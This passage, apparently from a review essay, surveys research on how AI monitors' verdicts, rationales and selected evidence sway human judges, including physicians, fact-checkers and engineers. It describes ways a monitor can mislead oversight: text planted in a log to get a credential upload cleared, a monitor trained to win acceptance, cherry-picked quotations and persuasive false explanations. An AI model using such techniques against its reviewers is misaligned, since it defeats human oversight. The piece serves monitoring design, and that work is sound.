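A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 used written explanations instead, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions from images. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a wrong AI answer lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when it came alone and by 21.1% when a language model explained it. (DHInsights doesn't specify whether these are percentage points.) The answer alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the drop, much as the recommendation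 alone produced most of the agreement at MIT Solve. When the AI was right, explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. Lay people followed the AI more closely when its answer was explained, whether it was right or wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because a vague statement contains little that a picture could contradict.

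Physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7% when it came with an explanation, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Explanations did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could be valuable in a monitoring system where an uncertain judge can pass the case to someone else.

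Clinicians in the *JAMA* trial, by contrast, became much less accurate when the model was wrong. The trials differ in the diseases, the images and the form of explanation, so it is hard to tell why the other group resisted better. Expertise alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had medical training and the experts at MIT Solve were swayed as much as the students. Resisting a wrong model may require the specific ability to see that a stated reason doesn't fit the case. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, probably had less of that ability than the physicians did.

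### When more detail makes a judge more suspicious

Explanations can also push a judge away from agreement. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, more detailed explanations made five language-model judges reject correct recommendations more often overall, even though every explanation argued for accepting them. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models, and the two Anthropic models barely changed. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% with no explanation to 96% with the most detailed one.

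The most detailed account included a claim to have re-examined the requirement that a flawed recommendation violated. This false assurance hid no errors. When the models rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the actual violation 98% of the time, so they were not catching errors just by rejecting everything.

Chen and colleagues trace much of the suspicion to how they displayed the evidence. In some trials, the customer reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections in those trials, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't connect a review to a restaurant. A longer account contains more claims, and a judge who cannot confirm a claim may treat it as false. Adding labels greatly reduced wrongful rejections, but some models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed.

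It would be risky to conclude from this experiment that human judges will recognize when a monitor's rationale is wrong. The judges were language models that had been told to verify claims and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and they were under no time pressure. The accounts they read came from the system under review, which is like a coding agent vouching for its own upload request rather than a monitor reporting on it. Most importantly, the judges could always see the review that exposed the error. An engineer who has a rationale about a log but not the log itself can't check one against the other.

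An explanation's content can also make people more suspicious of the AI. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study co-authored by Maria De-Arteaga in which explanations highlighted either gender or task-relevant features. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when gender was highlighted, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others. As with Chen's models, the explanations changed how readily the judges rejected the AI's work but didn't make them better at spotting its errors.

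A judge's own interests can affect whether they read a rationale. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI rated women or non-white borrowers less favourably, participants overrode its profit-maximising advice more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An engineer who badly wants the build fixed might likewise prefer not to read the monitor's reasons for blocking the upload.

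### Asking for the judge's own view first

If the verdict anchors the judge because it comes first, one remedy is to have the judge record a decision before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept an answer. In the other two, people had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Among 199 participants, the three designs together reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation right away, but did not eliminate it. The main comparison pooled the designs, so it doesn't show how much recording a decision first helps by itself.

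The *Nature Medicine* study gives more direct support. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own assessment, and that the findings support interfaces that make users commit to a first hypothesis. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) also reports less over-reliance with partial explanations, which leave the person to complete some of the reasoning. Completing a partial explanation is presumably less work than deciding unaided, because it gives people a starting point.

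In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be least effective for the judges most likely to over-rely on the monitor.

A judge who must read every case to form a view first also loses the time that a rationale could save. In the earlier example, with a reading cost of 0.5 per case, an honest monitor's rationales saved 147.5 by sparing the judge the reading. The judge gives up that saving in exchange for protection against misleading rationales.

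A judge can enter a first answer without doing the reading, but that answer won't be very useful. Anthropic's testers refused fewer commands as a session went on, and judges could similarly start giving compulsory first answers out of habit. People may also defend a view once they have recorded it, which would help when the monitor is wrong but make them rely on it too little when it is right.

Recording first views also helps measure over-reliance, because that requires knowing what the judge would have decided alone, which is normally unknown. If engineers recorded a first view on a random sample of flags, and someone later established which of those actions were harmful, their employer could count how often the monitor had led them to abandon a correct decision and how often a mistaken one. For a sample of 50 flags, the extra reading would cost at most 25, at 0.5 per flag.

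## Showing the evidence without the argument

Showing the judge only the evidence is another way to avoid anchoring, and unlike requiring the judge to form a view first, it still saves time. The monitor searches the material and picks out what seems to matter, but leaves the conclusion to the judge.

The most detailed test of this idea comes from Google DeepMind, though it concerns facts rather than an agent's actions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and the correct answer for each was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

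### How the DeepMind assistant worked

The researchers trained a Gemini model to check the same sentences. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims and searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each one. Every search returns about five pages, with a short extract from each. The model selects the most relevant quotations from these extracts, and these make up the evidence. It then writes its reasoning, a short explanation for each claim that cites the quotations by number. Finally, it judges each claim and the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if all its claims do.

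The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common judgment among the remaining runs as the AI's answer and used the share of those runs that gave this answer as its confidence score. Answers with higher scores were more often correct.

Across all sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. The researchers therefore accepted the AI's answer when it was confident and sent those 280 sentences to people.

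### What each display did

Ten separate groups of about 72 people each then rated the low-confidence sentences. One group worked without the AI's help, and each of the others saw a different part of its output. Everyone could do their own research online. Groups that saw evidence also saw the search results.

| Shown to the raters | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
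|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Judgment | No significant change | Better | No significant change |
| Judgment and confidence | No significant change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence and reasoning (two groups, with and without confidence) | No significant change | Better | No significant change |
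| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 69.8% | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | No significant change | 84% | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite answers | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper gives two figures for unassisted accuracy, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower figure fits the split between right and wrong cases, so evidence probably raised accuracy by 6 percentage points rather than 4.

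Evidence was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, perhaps because a wrong judgment can still come with useful quotations. The full output without a confidence score helped more when the AI was right, but a loss when the AI was wrong nearly cancelled that gain. Raters' overall accuracy of 69.8% with this display implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% unassisted.

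Showing evidence has a less certain advantage over the other displays than over no assistance. It did significantly better than the judgment with confidence and than the opposing outputs, but not significantly better than any other display, including the full output. The statistical support for its advantage over no assistance (p = 0.023) is also modest, given that this was the best of nine comparisons.

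Showing the AI's judgment alone caused no significant over-reliance, but showing it with confidence, or with evidence and reasoning, did. This contrast is easy to overinterpret. Where the AI was wrong, the estimated drops in accuracy were roughly 4 to 8 points for the judgment alone and the two displays of reasoning without a judgment. The drop was about 9 points for the judgment with confidence, just large enough to be significant. The judgment alone also raised accuracy where the AI was right, so people were following it to some extent.

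When the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right, unassisted raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgment still over-relied on them. Higher pay did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where errors were easy to see. But a rater checking facts may be unable to tell which explanation is wrong, even if they want the bonus.

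The raters in this experiment received every sentence on which the AI was unsure, so being asked gave them no hint about the answer. This would be hard to reproduce with a monitor. If an engineer receives quotations only when the monitor has flagged an action, the engineer can infer the verdict from receiving them. To withhold the verdict, the designer would also have to send the engineer some actions that the monitor had cleared, or choose cases by the monitor's uncertainty, as DeepMind did.

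### The gain for the whole system

People rated only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, so even a large improvement in their ratings has a limited effect on overall accuracy. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Sending the uncertain sentences to unassisted people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and sending them to people with evidence raised it to 91.3%.

Both of the higher figures use the majority vote of several people on each sentence. A single engineer usually decides on an agent's request, so evidence would add less there. A 6-point improvement on about 15% of cases amounts to slightly under one point overall.

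The 91.3% also came from a later round that was open to people who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to it. They chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the benefit might be smaller on new sentences.

The system also relies on the confidence score. A compromised monitor could report high confidence in a false verdict, and no person would then review the case, however well the designer had chosen what to display.

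### When raters have had practice

In a further round, the researchers drew on the same pool of people, many of whom had become more experienced at checking facts. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. They were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones, slightly more than the less experienced raters had been with evidence.

Evidence no longer helped, as the system as a whole reached 90.5% with it and 90.3% with unassisted raters. Practice alone could therefore account for about half of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The full output with confidence lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the full output made no significant difference to individual accuracy on them.

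Practised raters may have learned to find the evidence without the assistant, since they could all search the web. An engineer who reviews the same kind of log every day might likewise stop needing the monitor's quotations, but would still need them for files the engineer has no time or permission to open.

Practice can also make people better at using AI advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams that each had two AI teammates. The teams gave their own answer first, then saw the AI answers with confidence scores and explanations. When the AI teammates disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The teams had seen which AI players were right in earlier rounds, a kind of feedback that Berger and colleagues found to be rare in experiments. But the study was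 observational and the teams chose their AI teammates, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from feedback.

A designer would therefore need to retest a display as the judges gain experience. A designer who tests it only with new judges could choose to show evidence that experienced judges don't need, or overlook the harm that a full explanation does to them.

### Passages and explanations in other fact-checking studies

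An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a different way of selecting the evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to check. For each claim, a retrieval program picked the ten Wikipedia passages it ranked as most relevant. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, read the passages and wrote a verdict with an explanation. The verdict was correct for 78% of the claims. The table shows how accurately the 80 people judged the claims.

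| Shown to the raters | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Overall, passages and explanations produced almost the same accuracy, 73% and 74%, up from 59% with the claim alone. Raters with explanations needed about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those with passages. But when the AI was wrong, explanations made raters less accurate than random guessing. Raters who had both took 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than those with passages alone. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

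The extra time is a drawback of showing only evidence. DeepMind's raters also took longer with every form of assistance than with none, and longest with only search results. Unselected material can take up a judge's time without improving the decision. The DeepMind evidence was shorter, usually a few sentences per quotation, whereas the Wikipedia passages averaged 188 words.

A more recent study seems more favorable to explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Participants then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

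Explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted a wrong prediction. The rates were 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% in the control group, which got neither. People reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But they read less of it when they had an explanation. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations.

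This contradicts the DeepMind result less than it seems to, because the two studies used different baselines. Jain and colleagues compared each display with no assistance, whereas Warren and colleagues compared explanations with a verdict and a certainty score. In the DeepMind study, showing a judgment with its confidence was enough to cause over-reliance, so Warren's control group may have had much of the same tendency to over-rely. Every group in the Copenhagen study saw both a verdict and evidence, so the study can't show whether people would have done better with evidence alone, or how much the evidence protected them.

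Explanations were also easier to check in some tasks than in others. Warren's explanations referred to specific parts of two documents that were one click away, and some participants noticed when an explanation and a document disagreed. The explanations in Si's experiment often came without any source to compare them with. Warren's participants could also choose to do more research, while DeepMind asked its raters to avoid skipping sentences where they could. An engineer who may ask for more time is more like Warren's participants.

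In Warren's pilot sessions, participants asked whether a claim was true often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make participants engage with the AI's advice. That was sensible for a study of explanations, but a designer who wants independent judgement may prefer the original behaviour.

### Giving both sides an argument

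Another way to avoid pushing the judge toward one answer is to present a persuasive argument for each. DeepMind's version showed raters two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. It caused no measurable over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest reported for the 280 sentences, though not significantly different from that of unassisted raters. Raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

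The two-sided explanations in Si's experiment protected people from some of the AI's mistakes. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%. But when it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, and raters did no better than with the passages alone. In written comments, they most often said they had chosen the more convincing side. Sometimes the model produced two explanations for the same answer despite its instructions, a useful clue that it had no good case for the other answer.

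A judge who compares two arguments may be judging how well each side argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, who each read a debate between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both drew on the same facts. When the researchers made one side's speeches more manipulative, judgments shifted toward that side.

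People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. This gap may come from differences in the stories' difficulty rather than from speaking order, because there were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

Among people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits the case for showing evidence, but people who already understood the story may have been more likely to mention the evidence that settled it.

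### Selecting evidence is also a way to steer

The main objection to an evidence-only design is that the monitor still selects what the judge sees, and a selection of genuine quotations can mislead. Suppose line 212 holds the password and line 340 shows that it expired last month. A monitor that quotes only line 212 makes the upload look more dangerous than it is. A compromised monitor could do the reverse by quoting a dozen harmless lines and leaving out the customers' addresses.

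Even an honest search for trouble can mislead a judge who doesn't allow for how the monitor searched. Suppose that a harmless log has 2,000 lines and each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking alarming, independently of the others. The probability that at least one looks alarming is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86.$$

A monitor that looks for the worst line will find an alarming one in 86% of harmless logs. If every harmful log also contains one, finding one multiplies the odds of harm by only 1/0.86, or about 1.16. A line drawn at random from a harmless log would be much less likely to be alarming. The judge therefore needs both the quotation and an account of how the monitor chose it.

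The DeepMind results suggest that much of the benefit comes from selecting the evidence. Compared with no assistance, search results alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points, while the same results with selected quotations raised it by 6 points. The difference between the two displays was not significant, but if it is real, selecting quotations helps the judge and also lets a monitor steer the judge's decision.

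Judges may also give quotations more credit than they deserve. Gor and colleagues found that in the quiz tournament, quotations were among the best predictors of which AI explanation a team would choose, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better predictors of whether the AI was right. In Warren's study, some participants treated evidence as more credible because it contained statistics, although they didn't know where the documents came from.

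None of these experiments used evidence selected to mislead. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and suspect it would be harder to notice in documents longer than the ones they used. Si's study comes closest to testing this, though not by design. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed to decide. People who relied on the passages were less accurate on those claims, and the AI's explanations were also wrong more often. But those claims may have been harder anyway, and nobody had chosen the passages to favour one answer.

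Leaving out information can affect people's decisions even when what remains is accurate. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment that withheld some potentially harmful AI predictions from clinicians. This reduced the overall harm from over-reliance but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition that is present. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance. The experiment did not withhold quotations, but an engineer could take a missing quotation the same way.

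### Checks on the selector

The simplest safeguard is a program that checks whether each quotation appears in the source. DeepMind built such a check into its assistant, which could quote only text that appeared word for word in its search results. Raters knew that the quotations were genuine but might still be irrelevant or insufficient. For a log file, the check is a plain text search. It would stop a monitor from inventing line 212, which matters because Si's raters found explanations with quotations convincing even when the quotations were wrong. But it would not catch a misleading selection of genuine lines. DeepMind used the check throughout and did not compare verified with unverified quotations, so its effect on people's decisions remains unmeasured.

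A judge with access to the full source could find what the monitor left out, if they looked. In Warren's study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside pages. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, so judges will probably use a quotation that opens the log at the right line, with the surrounding lines visible, more than a link to the whole file. A judge is still unlikely to read thousands of lines to find line 340. All of DeepMind's raters could consult the wider web, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection this access gave.

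A second selector could look for evidence the first one omitted. The designer might ask another model to find the best evidence that the upload is safe, or to choose relevant lines without knowing the monitor's verdict. If both selectors are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same line. An AI selector that knows the monitor's verdict may also interpret the evidence to fit it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes AI judges that kept the same evidence after receiving a suggestive cue but weighed it differently to fit the cue. This is a reason to withhold the verdict from the second selector too.

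The experiments on two-sided explanations and debates come close to testing this safeguard, but their opposing sides supplied arguments as well as evidence, so they can't show how a judge would do with only two competing sets of quotations. The retrieval program in Si's experiment is a better model for a selector that isn't supporting a verdict, because it ranked passages only by their relevance to the claim. When the AI's explanation was wrong, people who read the retrieved passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for people who read the explanation. A monitoring system could add a similar search, for example one that retrieves every line mentioning the same password, including the line that records its expiry. An attacker who can write to the log could still plant text for that search to find.

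## Explanations written to mislead

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong by accident. Suppose instead that an attacker has added a false line to the log: "All credentials in this file are expired test values." The monitor reads the line and clears the upload, and the reason it gives the engineer is a claim the attacker chose for its effect.

### Three sources of compromise

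Planted text like this can mislead a monitor that otherwise works well. The monitor's rationale may even be faithful, citing the planted line that produced the verdict. In that case, the engineer can see what the clearance depends on.

A monitor can also acquire an unwanted aim in training. For example, if developers rewarded it whenever people accepted its reports, it could learn to write reports that people accept whether or not they are true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

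The third source is an outside attacker who tampers with the monitor or its report. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) list several routes, including malicious training data, altered instructions and software that rewrites the explanation before it reaches the screen. If the attacker rewrites only the explanation, the verdict can still be correct.

The monitor's past record is a poor guide in all three cases. Planted text affects only the logs that contain it, so a good record on other logs is weak evidence that the monitor's explanation of this log is accurate. An attacker may start rewriting explanations after the monitor has built up a good record. A monitor with an unwanted aim may report accurately on everything that doesn't bear on that aim, and a second copy would be a poor check because it would share the aim.

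### How much trust survives a wrong answer

Fan and colleagues tested whether misleading explanations can keep people trusting wrong answers. They gave 205 adults 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model had written the explanations for the wrong answers to make those answers convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for their rating.

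The main measure is the "trust miscalibration gap":

$$\Delta T = \bar{T}_{\text{misleading}} - \bar{T}_{\text{honest}}$$

Here $\bar{T}_{\text{misleading}}$ is the average trust when the answer is wrong and the explanation defends it, and $\bar{T}_{\text{honest}}$ is the average trust when the answer is right and the explanation is valid. If people could tell the two apart, the gap would be large and negative. A gap of zero means that people trusted the wrong answers as much as the right ones, and a positive gap means that they trusted the wrong answers more.

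| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | about 4.4 | about 4.8 | −0.37 |
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Biology and medicine | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |

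Fan and colleagues emphasise that average trust was nearly equal, at 4.53 and 4.59, but those averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants attributed to the explanation. People who knew the answer often cited their own knowledge instead, so those ratings were excluded. Across all ratings, trust was lower when the answer was wrong, but only by slightly more than a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The results by difficulty matter more for oversight. People resisted false explanations on easy questions, but on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

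Fan and colleagues name three groups as the most vulnerable: younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, and those with less formal education only 0.19 points less. The gap was over half a point for people with bachelor's or master's degrees. The first two groups may overlap, because the researchers recruited partly at a university and many of the youngest participants were presumably still studying for a degree.

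The case for calling the third group vulnerable is weaker. People with the strongest initial trust in AI rated wrong answers 1.17 points below right ones, a bigger drop than in any age or education group, so by the study's own measure they were good at telling the two apart. Fan and colleagues count them as vulnerable because their trust in wrong answers, at 4.61, was still higher than that of other groups.

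The study does not settle whether a designer should withhold explanations. Every answer came with one, so the study does not show how much participants would have trusted the wrong answers without explanations. Participants also made no decisions. The survey asked how much they trusted the explanation, and the paper treats that trust as willingness to rely on the answer.

### Real evidence with a harmless reading

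A misleading explanation can also undermine a correct verdict. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) started with scam messages that a detection program had correctly flagged. The program identified the words that had influenced it most. A language model then explained each flag, either treating these words as signs of a scam or citing them while playing down the risk. One message said that a bank account had been suspended and asked for updated details. The misleading explanation cited the suspension and the request but described them as routine fraud prevention.

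Twenty-eight people each rated nine explanations on scales from 1 to 5, giving 252 sets of ratings. The table compares explanations that cited the program's evidence in a plain style.

| Average rating | Warning kept | Risk played down |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| Appropriateness | 4.14 | 3.22 |
| Reasoning | 3.92 | 3.14 |
| Reference to evidence in the message | 3.89 | 3.66 |

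The raters noticed that something was wrong with the misleading explanations, since they rated them less helpful and less appropriate, but they still saw them as based on evidence. An and colleagues call this a "grounding illusion". The name overstates the result. Raters were asked how far each explanation referred to specific cues in the message, and the misleading ones did refer to them. For this to be an illusion, those references would have to lead people to conclude that the message was safe, and the study didn't measure that.

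The sample is also too small to establish that the evidence rating stayed about as high. In the paired comparison it fell by 0.39, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.94 to a rise of 0.16. The raters also knew that the message was risky, because the helpfulness question was about how well the explanation showed why it was risky. A judge, such as an engineer who reads that passwords in build logs are usually test values, does not have this hint.

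Two language models rated the same explanations lower, giving the misleading ones 1.0 and 1.5 for helpfulness. A second model might catch an explanation that contradicts the flag it accompanies, although these models had the same hint as the human raters.

This attack is a clear argument against passing a monitor's rationales on to human decision-makers. The flag was right and the quoted words were genuine, so a program that checks quotations would have found nothing wrong. An engineer who received only the flag, or only the quotation, would never have seen the reassuring interpretation.

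### An advisor that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop following an AI advisor that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often it persuaded them. The researchers had warned participants that the model might be wrong.

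In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about. The model persuaded them 95% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right and 61% if all had been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. These students rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but they were about as likely to be persuaded by it.

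The third experiment, with 420 students, is closer to the choice between a verdict and an explanation. Some students discussed the questions with the model, while others saw only a message stating which answer was correct. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it.

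| The advisor's record on the first four questions | Discussion, with feedback | Discussion, no feedback | Bare answer, with feedback | Bare answer, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after discussion, compared with 17% after being given only the answer. The effect of a written rationale probably falls between the two, because it contains an argument but doesn't allow for replies to objections.

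Judges can learn from feedback, and it protected students well against an advisor that was always wrong. But when the advisor had been right four times and then argued for a falsehood, feedback made students easier to mislead. Two-thirds of those who had feedback gave up an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who had none. The groups were small, with 39 to 61 students each. Still, a monitor that is accurate until it encounters planted text would have the same kind of record as this advisor. Testing it on cases with known answers would strengthen the judge's trust without revealing the problem, unless some of those cases also contained planted text.

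Feedback also didn't show people why the advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, students who had the always-wrong advisor rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). An engineer's employer would need to know which it was, because a monitor that makes mistakes may only need a different threshold, but the employer should take a compromised one out of service.

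### Catching a false argument

A false argument gives the judge more to find fault with than a bare false verdict does. The first four questions of the third experiment provide some evidence that people use this opportunity. Students without feedback who disagreed with the model could tell good advice from bad only when they heard an argument for it. Discussion persuaded them 81% of the time when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong, while the bare answer persuaded them 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

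They also accepted more bad advice when they heard an argument, so which format is better depends on how often the advisor is right. Suppose it is right in a share $p$ of disagreements and all mistakes count equally. The share of students who end up with the correct answer is then

$$A_{\text{discussion}} = 0.81p + 0.52(1-p), \qquad A_{\text{bare}} = 0.25p + 0.68(1-p).$$

Discussion does better than the bare answer only if the advisor is right in more than about 22% of disagreements. An honest monitor could easily exceed that rate when the judge knows less than it does. A compromised monitor is always wrong in the cases that serve its aim, and in those cases discussion leaves 52% of students with the correct answer, compared with 68% for the bare answer.

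This calculation is only a rough guide. The always-right and always-wrong advisors spoke to different students, and Jones and colleagues had not planned the comparison. In the discussions, the advantage for true answers was also small on the first question (65% against 59%) and grew later.

Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points with people who had been 90% confident. The gap arose mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to talk out of their answer. By this measure, an engineer who knows the log well has a fair chance of catching a false reason, while one who is unsure has almost none.

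Some of the false arguments failed because the advisor conceded. In the third experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 conceded to the student in 8.1% of discussions, nearly always when it was defending a falsehood. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, didn't concede in any of its 702 discussions. Jones and colleagues had dropped the positions that were hardest to defend by then, but they attribute most of the remaining difference to the change of model. With newer models, false arguments may therefore fail this way less often.

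The fourth experiment also compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who had the same instructions to persuade. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of all discussions and the humans in 65%. On the final question, human advisors did much better when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood (65% against 33%). For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (78% against 63%). This suggests that an AI's false arguments are harder to spot than a person's, although the two gaps did not differ significantly.

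### From debates and donations to a reviewer with logs

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on AI's persuasive ability, from four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, AI systems and humans tried to change people's views on British policy questions, which people rated on a scale from 0 to 100. The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

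A trained reviewer who can open the logs can check whether a password has expired, whereas no document settles whether a policy is good or a charity deserves a donation. Knowledge helped a little even in the policy conversations, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the topic and 5.4 among those who knew more. Training may also protect people, since the physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study were much harder to mislead than lay people.

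The experiments on false explanations largely ruled out the checking a reviewer would do. Fan and colleagues excluded nine participants who had repeatedly left the survey page, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who reported using outside sources. Their results therefore describe people who could judge the AI's argument only by what they already knew. Fan and colleagues suggest their estimates are a lower bound for more complex settings, where time pressure and other features of an interface could add to the effect. That may be right for a hurried reviewer, but access to the logs would reduce the effect.

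How much that access helps depends on how much the reviewer can check. The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This result is one argument for restricting what a monitor may write.

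A long rationale can use up a reviewer's time in the same way. If it makes ten claims, one of them false, and the reviewer has time to check only two at random, the chance of finding the false one is 20%. A reviewer who knows which claim the verdict depends on can do much better by checking that claim first, but a compromised monitor can't be relied on to identify it.

None of these experiments tested trained reviewers with access to the underlying records. Access protects reviewers only if they check the records, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the commands were on their screens. In the case of the planted line, an engineer with access to the company's credential store could expose the lie by looking up the password there.

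## Limiting the monitor to a few possible answers

A short rationale can still be false. The planted line about expired test values is only nine words long, and a monitor that repeated it could persuade the engineer to approve the upload. A stricter rule would let the monitor do nothing but pick an answer from a list written by the designer. The verdict-only design follows this rule, and in its simplest form the list has two answers.

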